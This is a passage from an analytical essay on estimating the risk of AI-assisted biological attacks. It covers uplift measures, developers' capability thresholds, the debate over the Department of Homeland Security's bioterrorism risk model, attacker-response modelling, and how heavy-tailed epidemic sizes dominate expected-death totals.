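Uplift leaves out how many people would try, so neither a difference in points nor a ratio shows which of two increases is more dangerous. In this invented example, the ratios are the same, but the smaller increase in points leads to ten times as many additional successes.

| | Small group | Large group |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate without AI | 1% | 0.1% |
| Success rate with AI | 11% | 1.1% |
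| Difference | 10 points | 1 point |
| Ratio | 11 | 11 |
| Attempts per year | 10 | 1,000 |
| Additional successes per year | 1 | 10 |

Counting deaths could reverse the ranking again. If a success by the small group killed 10,000 people on average and a success by the large group killed 100, the small group would account for 10,000 additional expected deaths a year and the large group for 1,000. The number of attempts may also rise with capability, as Righetti assumed, and no measure of uplift includes that rise.

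### Acting on a threshold without counting deaths

Supporters of capability thresholds can reply that a developer does not need a casualty estimate to act. GovAI explains that Anthropic's policy, rewritten in February 2026, commits the company to a minimum set of protections when its models reach the chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do. These include filters on the model's inputs and outputs, access controls, and security for the model itself. To apply the rule, Anthropic only has to judge what the model can do.

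Developers can also prepare before a model reaches a threshold. OpenAI announced that it expected future models to reach the High level in biology and described the safeguards it was putting in place. It could do this without first determining how many people might misuse the models.

The reply is convincing when safeguards cost little compared with the harm that almost any analyst would expect. Suppose safeguards cost $50 million a year and a government values preventing a death at $10 million. The safeguards are worth their cost if they prevent at least five expected deaths a year. If one analyst thinks they would prevent 20 and another thinks 20,000, their estimates differ by a factor of a thousand, but both analysts should favor adopting the safeguards.

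This argument is much less convincing when the response is expensive. If the only effective response were to withhold a model worth $10 billion a year to its users, doing so would have to prevent 1,000 expected deaths a year to justify the cost. The two analysts would then reach opposite conclusions, and no test of the model's capability could show which was right.

### How much uplift is too much

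Someone also has to decide where to set the threshold. Raman and colleagues observe that capability thresholds do not remove the need to estimate risk, because they contain a less explicit judgement about how much risk is tolerable. A developer who requires stronger safeguards at a ten-point increase but not at nine has accepted whatever harm a nine-point increase would cause, even if nobody has estimated it.

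Critics complain that developers do not define how much uplift they would consider material. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the policies of twelve developers against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other industries. Every developer scored below 25% on defining the risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. The scores involve some subjective judgement and predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy, but the first of Anthropic's current thresholds still depends on the word "significantly".

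OpenAI's High threshold has a similar gap. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an article in the newsletter AI Lab Watch, objects that it doesn't specify whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. If novices meant the 20 million science and technology graduates in Righetti's model, the threshold would be 2,000 people on the first reading and 20 million on the second. Evaluators with the same test results could therefore reach different conclusions about whether a model had met the threshold.

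Anthropic says it can't specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, because AI is developing too quickly. This is a reason to leave some room for judgement, since setting a precise number on the wrong test could be worse than describing the concern in general terms. But a vaguer description leaves more of the decision to a company with a commercial interest in the outcome.

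### The Berkeley recommendations

Raman and colleagues are among the few to propose numbers. They would treat a model as an intolerable risk if it provides a "substantial" increase in capability at any relevant stage of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. The definition of "substantial" depends on how the evaluators rate the model:

- If they estimate an attacker's chance of success, the limit is an increase of 25 percentage points.
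- If they score the accuracy or completeness of attack plans, the limit is also 25 points.
- If they compare people with experts, the limit is halfway from novice to expert level, provided that the gain is at least ten points.

They set these limits below expert level to leave a margin of safety. They also argue against treating every detectable increase as intolerable, since that would punish developers for running sensitive tests. A large enough trial could find a statistically significant increase of just one point.

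They present the 25 points as provisional and compare them with an earlier warning level used by Anthropic. They did not derive the 25 points from an estimate of deaths, and they acknowledge that help to novices might be tolerable if attacks were almost certain to fail for other reasons. They prefer to be cautious because there are no reliable estimates of how likely attacks are to fail.

Measurement error can make it unclear whether a result is within the limit. Raman and colleagues suggest that a developer could compare either the average uplift or the upper end of its confidence interval with the limit. For the core sequence in the trial by Hong and colleagues, the average uplift was −1.4 points, with a 95% interval of roughly −9 to +6, so both figures are below the 25-point limit. For the task in which 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, the average was 13.5 points, with an interval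 of roughly −2 to +29. If that task counted as a stage of an attack, the average would be below the limit but the upper end would not. Raman and colleagues would then ask for a larger study. With the same success rates, a trial would need about 135 people in each group, instead of 76 or 77, to bring the upper end down to 25 points.

The verdict can also depend on which of the three ratings the evaluators choose. In Righetti's scenario, AI raises the laboratory success rate of science and technology graduates from 1% to 11%. This ten-point gain would be tolerable on the first rating because it is well below the 25-point limit. It would be intolerable on the third, which sets the limit halfway between the novice and expert success rates. People with doctorates in laboratory biology succeed 20% of the time without AI, so the halfway point is 10.5%, which the graduates using AI just exceed.

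A limit for each stage can also miss a large combined effect. Suppose an attack has four stages, and AI raises the chance of completing each from 40% to 60%. No stage crosses the 25-point limit, but the chance of completing all four rises from 2.6% to 13%, a fivefold increase. If AI instead raised the chance at a single stage from 50% to 75% and left the others unchanged, it would cross the limit but multiply the overall chance by only 1.5.

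The choice of baseline raises a similar problem over time. If a developer compares each new model with the one before, ten releases could add 30 points in total without any of them crossing the limit, because each adds only three. Raman and colleagues warn that using existing models as the baseline could let overall risk keep growing, particularly for models that anyone can download, because their developers cannot withdraw them. Anthropic avoids this in its threshold for new weapons by using the best AI models of 2023 as a fixed baseline.

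Raman and colleagues do not think companies should set such limits alone. They cite a survey in which between 51% and 78% of AI experts agreed that third parties should set them. An outside body would still have to choose between 10 points and 25. To defend its choice, it would need some view of how many people would attempt an attack and how many would die.

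## The case against assigning probabilities to biological attacks

Expected deaths and exceedance probabilities both require an estimate of how likely people are to attempt an attack. Critics argue that such an estimate can mislead even when experts produce it carefully, because attackers choose what to do and may respond to the defences they see. The argument predates today's AI systems, and much of it comes from a dispute over how the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) assessed bioterrorism in the years after the anthrax letters.

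### The Homeland Security model

A 2004 presidential directive told the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to assess biological threats every two years to guide biodefence spending. According to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, DHS completed its first assessment in January 2006. It then asked their research arm, the National Research Council, to review the method. The council published its review in 2008 as *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment: A Call for Change*.

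The review's technical chapter, the National Academies' *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, describes the model that DHS's contractor built. It was an event tree, a branching diagram in which each complete path is one scenario. The tree had 17 stages, from how often a group would attempt attacks to whether anyone would detect one. Experts supplied a probability for every branch, including those that represented terrorists' decisions. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gave the scenario's probability, and multiplying that by the estimated deaths gave the scenario's contribution to expected deaths.

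The analysts calculated expected deaths separately for 28 biological agents, using a tree of attack scenarios for each. If an agent was used, a typical scenario had a probability of about 1 in 10 billion and killed tens of thousands of people or more. A scenario with 50,000 deaths would add only 0.000005 expected deaths, but the largest tree had almost 193,000 scenarios. The analysts sampled 500 versions of each tree to reflect the experts' uncertainty, reported the mean and the 5th to 95th percentile range, and ranked the agents.

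### What the reviewers rejected

DHS divided every result by the total for all 28 agents, so the published means added up to one. Suppose three threats are expected to cause 600, 300 and 100 deaths a year, or 60%, 30% and 10% of the total. If better detection cut each threat's expected deaths by two thirds, these shares would not change. The National Academies used a similar example of a threefold reduction to argue that the published results were useless for managing risk.

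DHS (2008) defended reporting relative risk in its response to a draft of the review. It said that officials at the White House and in the department had asked for this measure, and that analysts could easily restore the original units. Ranking threats this way helps someone decide which to study first, but it can't show whether any of them justifies the cost of a new vaccine or detector.

The reviewers also found the model needlessly complicated and, in places, wrong. One formula was meant to calculate the expected number of attacks in a series after the first had succeeded, if each further attack had a fixed chance of evading the authorities. If that chance is 90%, the correct answer is 10, but DHS's original formula gave 1.25 and its replacement gave 91. The reviewers chose the 90% as an illustration, so the example does not show how far off the published results were. DHS replied that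 most of the alleged errors were misunderstandings and that the one real mistake had not affected the results.

The reviewers' most important objection was that experts had to state in advance how likely terrorists were to choose each option, and those probabilities then stayed fixed. If scientists discovered that an agent was far more harmful than previously thought, the model's estimate of deaths would rise, but the probability of terrorists using the agent would not change. The reviewers wanted attack probabilities to come from an analysis of what terrorists are trying to achieve and what defences they can see.

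They objected to only some probabilities. For uncertain events, they recommended asking experts for a single probability instead of a range, because expected deaths depend only on the average probability at each branch if errors at different branches are unrelated. An expert who thinks a chance is equally likely to be 10% or 30% can say 20%.

The reviewers' interim report called the method adequate but incomplete, but the draft that DHS received in January 2008 advised against basing decisions on it until the faults were corrected. *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008), written by five committee members, summarises the final position that the 2006 model was inadequate and should not be the foundation for later assessments. In its public *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report on the 2006 Bioterrorism* (2008),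 DHS promised to adopt the recommendations it found credible and substantiated.

Parnell and colleagues argue that, before the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts using the DHS method would have assigned small probabilities to the choice of target and weapon, and that the product would have made the threat look insignificant. But a small probability for one precise scenario is not a mistake if the model also includes all the similar scenarios, and hindsight makes any attack that happened look more predictable than it was. Their objection to fixed probabilities is much stronger when a defender uses those probabilities to choose a defence.

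### When a defence moves the attacker

Suppose that one attack will occur this year, with an 80% chance that it hits the first of two targets and a 20% chance that it hits the second. An attack on either would kill 1,000 people. The defender can protect only one target, which would reduce deaths from an attack there to 100. If these probabilities stay fixed, protecting the first target reduces expected deaths from 1,000 to 280 (0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 1,000).

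| Attacker's response to the defence | Chance of attack on first and second targets | Expected deaths | Deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80%, 20% | 280 | 720 |
| Half of those who would have hit the first target move | 40%, 60% | 640 | 360 |
| All move to the second target | 0%, 100% | 1,000 | 0 |

If the attacker always switches to the second target, the predicted reduction in deaths disappears, even though every input was correct before the defender acted. If an attack on that target would kill 1,500 people, the defence would even raise expected deaths from 1,100 to 1,500.

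If one AI company makes its models harder to misuse, some would-be attackers may switch to another company's models. An estimate that treats their choice of model as fixed would then overstate how many deaths the safeguard prevents. Estimates for measures that reduce the harm from any attack, such as a faster public health response, are less prone to this error because attackers gain less by switching.

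Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt, two risk analysts, answered this objection in a note for DHS. They argued that all probabilities depend on what the analyst knows, so experts can estimate the chance of an attack under present defences and re-estimate it when the defences change. In the example, they would replace 80% and 20% with new figures before calculating the saving. They also pointed out that people find it easier to judge which of two attacks is more likely than to estimate the absolute probability of either.

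The two analysts polled seven specialists in risk analysis. Five agreed that probabilistic methods and event trees are useful for assessing terrorism risk. One of the five was John Garrick, who co-wrote the definition of risk as a set of scenarios, probabilities and consequences. The other two had reservations but wanted to supplement these methods, not abandon them. The specialists may not have been familiar with the DHS assessment, so the poll supports the general approach more than the way DHS used it in 2006.

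Re-estimating the probabilities is a sound answer for one proposed defence, but it becomes impractical when a government is comparing hundreds of combinations of defences, because the experts would have to predict the attacker's response to each. To do that, they would need a theory of how attackers choose, which is what the reviewers had asked DHS to provide.

### Attackers who know more than the analyst

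Ezell, von Winterfeldt and colleagues published a version of their argument in 2010. Brown, who had served on the review committee, and Cox replied in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011) that even well-trained, unbiased experts can give probabilities that lead to bad decisions.

An attacker who has seen the defender's estimates can make them wrong or right by responding to them. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who expects strong defences against the top two, and thinks the bottom two too hard, will choose the third, and that choice makes the ranking wrong. A less confident attacker might copy whichever attack the experts think most likely to succeed, which would make the ranking correct even if the experts had drawn it up at random. Keeping the estimates secret would prevent both outcomes, but it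 would also stop outsiders from checking them.

Keeping the estimates secret does not solve the problem if attackers can do their own research. In Brown and Cox's main example, plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has a 60% chance. Without defences, either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can prepare heavily for one plan, which cuts its death toll to 100,000, or lightly for both, which cuts each toll to 200,000. The attacker wants only to succeed and will pick whichever plan looks more likely to work.

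Based on the defender's information, the attacker will choose B, so the defender should prepare heavily for B. But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work. There is a 40% chance that it would not, in which case the attacker would try A. Brown and Cox calculate that preparing heavily for B would save an expected 540,000 lives, while preparing lightly for both A and B would save 576,000. The table gives expected deaths for this case and for two others they describe, calculated the same way.

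| Defence | Attacker learns nothing useful | Attacker learns whether B would work | Attacker learns whether each plan would work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy against B | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Light against both | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

The right defence depends on what the attacker can learn, which the defender can't infer from the probabilities of 30% and 60%. If the defender doesn't know, Brown and Cox recommend listing the attack probabilities consistent with the available evidence and choosing the defence with the best worst case. Here that defence is to prepare lightly for both, which results in 144,000 deaths at worst instead of 342,000. However, it leads to 60,000 more expected deaths if the attacker turns out to have learned nothing.

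By Brown and Cox's own numbers, letting the attacker investigate both plans raises the chance of a successful attack from 60% to 72%, although they suggest that the defender is safest in this case because the attacker will sometimes give up. The chance that an attack takes place falls from 100% to 72%, but every attack that takes place succeeds. AI advice that helped people recognise unworkable plans could likewise reduce attempts while increasing successes, so fewer attempts would not necessarily mean less risk.

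Plentiful data would not necessarily help either. In another of their invented examples, type B attacks are easier than type A for both skilled and unskilled attackers. Skilled attackers succeeded in 50% of A attacks and 91% of B attacks, and unskilled attackers in 5% and 10%. But skilled attackers made nearly all their attempts with A, and unskilled attackers made most of theirs with B, so the overall success rates are 46% for A and 11% for B, which makes A look like the greater threat. If the defender strengthens defences against A and everyone turns to B, each group's success rate will roughly double.

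DHS maintained that its intelligence analysts had already considered terrorists' goals and reasoning when they gave their probabilities. Brown and Cox replied that such probabilities could be "worse than useless" when the attacker knows things the analysts do not. Their examples prove that this can happen but don't show how often it does. Fixed probabilities would be a much better fit for an attacker who knows little and rarely changes plans.

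### Modelling the attacker's choice

Analysts can try to calculate the attacker's response instead of asking experts to guess it. Parnell and colleagues describe three methods. The first is a decision tree in which terrorists and the government make choices and only the remaining events are random. In the second, the defender moves first, the attacker responds to the visible defences, and the defender then limits the damage with the resources already in place. The third is a game-theoretic model in which the consequences are random.

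The method with three moves is called a defender-attacker-defender model. In the example with two targets, suppose the defender could instead divide the money and reduce the toll at each target to 400. With fixed probabilities, protecting only the first target looks better, with 280 expected deaths rather than 400. If the model assumes that the attacker seeks the highest toll, protecting only the first target leads to 1,000 deaths, so dividing the money is better. Newswise's *Risk Analysts Propose New Ways to Assess Terrorist Risk* reports that Parnell and his co-researchers compared a model of this type with standard risk analysis and found that the standard method can rank risks differently and may underestimate them.

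DHS objected that such models assume an attacker who always knows which choices will do the most damage. Biological attacks involve many steps whose effects are hard to foresee, and even the government's own experts could not always predict the consequences after ten years of specialised modelling. A realistic model would need to use the consequences that terrorists expect, and DHS had even less evidence about these expectations than about terrorists' actions.

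This is a serious objection to treating these models' output as a forecast. The reviewers had partly conceded it by describing their result as a conservative estimate of risk. A government that planned only for an all-knowing attacker could spend heavily on defending against attacks that no real group would think of.

An analyst can also assume something between fixed probabilities and a perfect opponent. For instance, attackers might choose each target with a probability proportional to both the deaths they expect to cause and how much the target appealed to them beforehand. In the example, protecting the first target would reduce its weight from 80 to 8, while the second would stay at 20. The chances of attack would become 29% and 71%, and the defence would prevent about 257 deaths, compared with 720 under fixed probabilities and none against a perfect opponent. This rule is a guess, but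 others can see it and vary it. Assuming that attackers do not respond is also a guess, and Brown and Cox's examples suggest it is often a poor one.

### Probabilities without a track record

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor discuss the chance that AI causes human extinction, but much of their reasoning applies to any unprecedented harm. They argue that forecasters have no comparable past events to count, as an insurer counts accidents among similar drivers, and no established theory of AI and society from which to calculate the risk, as a physicist sometimes can. That leaves personal judgement, and in their view putting a number on it makes opinion look like measurement.

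Accurate forecasts on other subjects do not fully answer the objections to assigning probabilities to biological attacks, because forecasters are mostly tested on events that are neither extremely unlikely nor far in the future. Suppose one forecaster gives each of a hundred unrelated disasters a 1% chance, and another gives each a 0.1% chance. If none of the disasters happens, the evidence favours the lower figure by only about 2.5 to 1. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate rare dangers tenfold for years without scoring noticeably worse.

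Narayanan and Kapoor also question the legitimacy of basing restrictions on an expert's unexplained probability, because a government owes the people it restricts reasons they can examine. They favour policies that would be worthwhile across a range of possible risk levels, including a negligible one, and oppose severe restrictions on AI development that depend on a high estimate.

The argument is weaker for epidemics than for extinction. Natural epidemics provide evidence about death tolls, laboratory trials provide some evidence about ability, and an analyst can publish each step of a calculation for others to challenge. The argument still mostly holds for the number of people who would attempt an attack, on which Righetti's sources differed by a factor of millions.

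### Giving advice without a single answer

In *Keep it complex* (Nature, 2010), Andy Stirling, a science policy researcher at the University of Sussex, argues that advisers can report several answers when the evidence supports them. He uses "risk" only for situations in which experts can confidently define both the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Uncertainty means that they can define the outcomes but not the probabilities, ambiguity means that people disagree about which outcomes matter or how to compare them, and ignorance means that even the list of outcomes is incomplete. A single probability suits only risk, but officials often press experts for one in the other three situations.

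Stirling illustrates the danger with published studies of the health and environmental effects of energy technologies. Individual studies tended to give narrow ranges, but results varied so much between studies that together they could support almost any ranking of the technologies. A government that read only one study would have seen a more precise estimate than the literature as a whole supported.

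He recommends "plural and conditional" advice, which sets out several reasonable conclusions and the assumptions and values on which each depends. For a biological safeguard, an adviser might report that it prevents 400 expected deaths a year if attackers cannot easily turn to another company's models, and 20 if they can. If the safeguard costs $1 billion a year and the government values preventing a death at $10 million, the annual benefit is $4 billion on the first assumption, which justifies the cost, and $200 million on the second, which does not. Officials who see both results know to investigate how easily attackers could switch models, which they would not learn from an average of 210 deaths.

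Officials still have to choose, and advice with several conclusions makes it easier for them to pick the convenient one. Stirling replies that officials already do this when they select their experts, and that open disagreement makes them more accountable for the choice.

In a 2009 article on quantitative risk assessment and terrorism, the risk researchers Terje Aven and Ortwin Renn proposed keeping probabilities but adding a qualitative assessment of the assumptions behind them, an approach called semi-quantitative assessment. It covers how uncertain each assumption is and how much the result depends on it. Aven and Renn treat probabilities as judgements that depend on background knowledge. Since that knowledge may be weak or wrong, a probability alone does not fully describe the risk. Righetti's ratings of the evidence for each of his inputs provide part of such an assessment, but a reader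 who sees only his figure of 12,000 deaths will miss them.

### Ranges, scenarios and robust decisions

The simplest alternative to a single probability is a range. Analysts who disagree widely about the probability can still support the same measure if it is cheap, as with the low-cost safeguards discussed earlier. If it is expensive, a range can help them find the probability above which the measure is worth its cost. For example, they might agree only that the yearly chance of a major epidemic is between 0.1% and 2%, and that such an epidemic would kill a million people on average. A measure that halved the chance would then prevent between 500 and 10,000 expected deaths a year. If it costs $20 billion a year and preventing a death is valued at $10 million, the measure is worth its cost only if the yearly chance is above 0.4%, so the analysts can focus on whether it is, rather than on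 the exact figure.

A range can also give false reassurance. Its ends are judgements too, and if it is too narrow it can mislead as much as a single number. If analysts widen it until everyone agrees, it may become too wide to rule anything out.

Scenarios avoid probabilities altogether. DHS used plausible, high-consequence scenarios alongside its ranking to estimate how many people an attack might expose. Like risk matrices, scenarios help hospitals and health agencies prepare but aren't enough for a government to decide how to divide its money. People may also disagree about which scenarios are plausible, for the same reasons they disagree about probabilities.

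Robust decision making compares policies across many possible futures. Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, developed it for problems of deep uncertainty, in which analysts cannot agree on the model, the probabilities or the value of outcomes. Analysts use computer models to test each available policy in hundreds or thousands of futures. They then look for the conditions in which a promising policy fails, and try to change the policy so that it copes with them. The goal is a policy that performs acceptably in most of the futures, even if it is the best in none.

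A small invented case shows the idea. The figures are expected deaths per year.

| Policy | Attackers keep using one company's models | Attackers switch to other models | AI adds little to the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new measure | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Safeguards at one company | 300 | 950 | 95 |
| Faster public health response | 500 | 500 | 50 |

If the government accepts up to 500 deaths, only the faster response stays within that limit in all three futures. The company's safeguards do better than the faster response if attackers keep using its models, but they fail if attackers switch to another company's. The next step is to look for a policy that still works if attackers switch, such as the same safeguards at every company.

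The method still depends on someone's judgement about which futures to include and what counts as acceptable. Leaving out an awkward future can make a fragile policy look robust, and including a very unlikely one can lead the government to reject a good policy because it fails in conditions that will probably never occur.

### The number inside the decision

Supporters of probabilities reply that a choice between policies, like a decision to release a model, implies an estimate even when nobody states one. The table above gives an example, if we assume that the two measures cost the same and ignore the possibility that AI adds little. The company's safeguards lead to fewer expected deaths than the faster response only if the chance that attackers keep using its models is above about 69%. A government that chooses the faster response to minimise expected deaths is acting as if the chance were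 lower.

The reply is correct, but the government's choice implies only that officials think the chance is below 69%. Officials who believe it is 5% can agree on the same policy as officials who believe it is 60%. A government may also choose the faster response to avoid the worst outcome, and then its choice implies no particular probability. An analyst can publish the 69% threshold without claiming to know the true chance, and ask those who prefer the company's safeguards why they think attackers would stay.

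## Adding up unlike threats, and how the largest dominate the total

A government that puts numbers on biological threats has to decide whether to add them together. The threats include poisonings by someone the victim knows, terrorist attacks with agents that do not spread from person to person, epidemics engineered by small groups, state weapons programmes, and laboratory accidents. Analysts can add up the expected deaths from all of these, but one threat may account for nearly the whole total, and it is usually the one they know least about.

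### One total for unlike threats

Suppose that poisonings with biological agents kill 20 people a year, one at a time, and that there is also a 0.15% chance each year of an epidemic that kills 2.5 million. The epidemic figures are the central values in Righetti's baseline.

| | Incidents per year | Deaths per incident | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisonings | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Epidemic | 0.0015 | 2.5 million | 3,750 |
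| Both | 20.0015 | about 188 | 3,770 |

Preventing every poisoning would lower the total by only 0.5%. No incident comes close to the average of about 188 deaths, since each kills either one person or 2.5 million.

Adding expected deaths across threats is sound because the expected value of a sum equals the sum of the expected values, whether or not the threats are related. A government that wants to prevent as many deaths as possible, on average, can therefore compare measures by how much each lowers the total.

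The next table adds invented figures for the other three threats.

| Threat | Incidents per year | Deaths per incident | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisonings by individuals | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Non-contagious attacks | 0.1 | 300 | 30 |
| Epidemics engineered by small groups | 0.0015 | 2.5 million | 3,750 |
| Attacks by states | 0.001 | 1 million | 1,000 |
| Laboratory accidents | 0.002 | 1 million | 2,000 |
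| Total | | | 6,800 |

Someone who sees only the 6,800 cannot tell who should act. Police can reduce poisonings, laboratory inspectors can reduce accidents, and diplomats may be able to restrain states. An AI developer's safeguards might substantially reduce the threat from small groups but do little about states that can build their own systems.

The rows also rest on different kinds of evidence. Police and hospitals can count poisonings, but the chance of an engineered epidemic is a judgement. Righetti's 90% range for that chance, from 0.02% to 1.4%, would put the total in the first example between about 500 and 35,000, and better data on poisonings would not narrow this range. The total can help a government decide where extra money would save the most lives on average, but it needs to appear with its rows, each with its own range.

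### Double counting and shared causes

Before adding the rows, an analyst has to check that no death is counted twice. An accident at a state weapons laboratory could count as an accident or as part of a state programme. If half the accidents in the table happened in such laboratories and the figure for states already included them, the total would be 1,000 too high. The simplest remedy is to assign each event to one row, for example by whether anyone released the agent on purpose.

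Published estimates overlap in the same way. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about all human-caused epidemics with more than 100,000 deaths, so its median of 0.3% includes most of the epidemics in Righetti's 0.15%. Adding the two would count those epidemics twice.

The benefits of different measures can overlap too. If safeguards on AI models and screening by DNA suppliers would each halve the chance of the epidemic, each alone would prevent 1,875 expected deaths a year. Together they would prevent about 2,810 if they worked independently, because the second would halve only the risk that remains after the first.

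Some threats also have a common cause. Righetti notes that terrorism comes in waves, and jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s. Heavy media coverage or a first successful attack might inspire imitators, although COVID-19 does not seem to have made ISIS or al-Qaeda more interested in biological weapons. A widely available AI system could be another common cause if it helped poisoners, small groups and states at the same time.

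A shared cause leaves the expected total unchanged as long as the estimate for each threat already allows for it. But it changes how the deaths arrive. Take two threats that each have a 1% yearly chance of killing a million people:

| | Threats are unrelated | Threats always occur together |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths per year | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Chance of at least one in a year | 1.99% | 1% |
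| Chance of both in a year | 0.01% | 1% |

A health service that could cope with one epidemic but not two would be a hundred times more likely to fail if the epidemics shared a cause than if they were independent. If the analysts had estimated each threat without considering the shared cause, the expected total would also be too low.

### Harms other than death

A total in deaths leaves out illness, lost income and lost schooling. Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023) include some of these losses in *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*. They cite estimates that COVID-19 caused 7 to 13 million excess deaths, reduced economic output by $13.8 trillion by 2024, and cost $10 to $17 trillion in future earnings through disrupted schooling.

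The deaths' share of this harm depends on the value of a statistical life. Glennerster and colleagues use a worldwide figure of $1.3 million, which puts 10 million deaths at $13 trillion, or about a third of the combined harm. Righetti uses $8.75 million, which puts the same deaths at $87.5 trillion, or about three quarters.

Economic losses are not proportional to deaths. The economist Larry Summers writes in *Using the lessons of economics to stop global pandemics before they start* that the SARS epidemic of 2003 cost the world economy $30 billion in four months. It killed fewer than 1,000 people, so the loss was more than $30 million per death. For COVID-19, lost output and schooling come to about $2.7 million per death. Counting only deaths may therefore understate the harm of small outbreaks relative to large ones. Part of the cost of SARS presumably came from the measures that kept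 its death toll low, so the comparison does not show that small outbreaks are worse per infection.

Adding these losses creates another risk of double counting. The value of a statistical life already reflects some of the income a worker would have earned had they lived, and a fall in national output may include the same income. Most of the output lost in a pandemic probably comes from disruption among the living, so the overlap may be small, but analysts should say how they handle it. Glennerster and colleagues leave out pain, suffering and the unpleasantness of isolation because these are hard to value.

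### Whether equal expected deaths deserve equal concern

Ten attacks a year that each kill ten people and a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of an attack that kills a million both amount to 100 expected deaths a year. People who think the two deserve equal concern point out that each victim loses the same thing in either case. A policy that gives extra weight to catastrophes, such as the especially strict limits some regulators set on large accidents, will sometimes spend money where it prevents fewer deaths.

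Fairness gives no clear reason to put extra weight on deaths that happen together either. Suppose that 1,000 people each face a 1% chance of death. If their risks are independent, about ten will die. If they share one fate, there is a 1% chance that all of them die. Each person's risk is the same in both cases, and some people might prefer the shared fate because it would spare them from losing their families.

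Those who favour giving large epidemics extra weight reply that a government can learn from a small attack and change its defences, while a large enough epidemic could disable the government. An epidemic that killed everyone would also prevent all future generations from existing, and a count of the dead would not include those generations.

An analyst can express this aversion by counting an event with d deaths as dᵃ, where a is greater than 1. The result is very sensitive to a. In an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people, each death counts 4.4 times as much as one fatal poisoning if a is 1.1, and 19 times as much if a is 1.2. There is no agreed way to choose the value of a.

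It seems better to estimate the additional harms of a catastrophe directly where possible, because critics can then dispute each estimate. Extra weight could still cover harms that nobody can estimate, such as the loss of institutions or of future generations. An analyst who adds economic damage to the total and also raises the weight to account for it counts that damage twice.

### How heavy tails make the average unstable

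The epidemic in the first example always kills 2.5 million people, but real epidemics vary enormously in size. Once an epidemic has occurred, the power law used earlier to convert the survey result becomes a Pareto distribution:

P(D ≥ x) = (m ÷ x)^α

where m is the smallest size included and α is the exponent. The mean is

mean = α × m ÷ (α − 1)

if α is greater than 1. If α is 1 or less, the mean is infinite.

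When α is 2, epidemics ten times as large are a hundred times rarer, so each tenfold step in size adds less to the mean than the one before. When α is 0.8, they are only about 6.3 times rarer, so each step adds about 1.6 times as much as the last and the sum grows without limit. Giving catastrophes extra weight makes the problem worse. For example, when α is 1.05, the mean number of deaths is finite, but the mean of d^1.1 is infinite.

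No epidemic can kill more people than exist, so the true mean must be finite. For a Pareto distribution with a cap of h deaths, Corral (2024), in *Moments of undersampled distributions*, gives the formula

mean = (αm ÷ (1 − α)) × ((h ÷ m)^(1 − α) − 1) ÷ (1 − (m ÷ h)^α)

for any α other than 1. The next table uses a minimum of 10,000 deaths and an exponent of 0.8.

| Largest possible epidemic | Mean deaths | Median deaths |
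|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 120,000 | 24,000 |
| 100 million | 210,000 | 24,000 |
| 1 billion | 360,000 | 24,000 |
| 8 billion | 570,000 | 24,000 |

Raising the cap from 10 million to 1 billion deaths triples the mean but leaves the median almost unchanged. With the higher cap, only about one epidemic in 260 kills more than 10 million people, yet those epidemics contribute two thirds of the mean. A historical record of 72 epidemics would have about a three-in-four chance of including none that large. An analyst who averaged a record without one would probably get a figure far below the true mean and could not detect the error from the data.

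### What the epidemic record suggests

In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2021), Marani, Katul and colleagues assembled a worldwide record of epidemics since 1600 and measured each one's intensity, meaning its deaths per year as a share of the world's population. They fitted a distribution to 395 epidemics up to 1945, of which 182 had a known death toll. They left out later epidemics because vaccines and treatments might have ended them.

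Above a low threshold, the intensities closely followed a generalised Pareto distribution over almost four orders of magnitude. For large events, this distribution behaves like a power law, with an exponent of about 0.71. The fitted curve changed little when Marani and colleagues randomly altered the recorded intensities by up to 50%.

The frequency of epidemics was much less stable. The yearly number varied ninefold over the period, and the chance of an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza ranged from 0.27% to 1.9% a year. Marani and colleagues estimated that, under recent conditions, an epidemic of that intensity would occur about once in 400 years, and one like COVID-19 about once in 59 years.

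Glennerster and colleagues used a version that Marani's team corrected in 2023, and estimated that an epidemic at least as severe as COVID-19 occurs once in 105 years. Their published formula implies that an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza occurs about once in 800 years. The 2021 recurrence times are therefore probably out of date, although the two analyses give nearly the same exponent.

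To calculate expected losses, Glennerster and colleagues had to choose a cap. They allowed no epidemic to kill more than 17.8 people per thousand in a year, which is the rate for the 1918 influenza if it killed 100 million people over three years. They describe this as conservative, and they also tested half that cap, twice that cap and no cap at all. They publish the results as money, but their formula also gives deaths. Applied to a world of 8 billion people, it produces these totals for natural epidemics:

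| Highest intensity allowed, in deaths per thousand people per year | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|
| 8.9 | 200,000 |
| 17.8 | 250,000 |
| 35.6 | 310,000 |
| 1,000 (everyone) | 860,000 |

Removing the cap more than triples the total, even though the formula implies that epidemics above 17.8 per thousand occur less than once every 1,700 years. Glennerster and colleagues estimate that future pandemics will cost between $350 billion and more than $2.1 trillion a year, depending on the scenario, with a central figure of about $700 billion.

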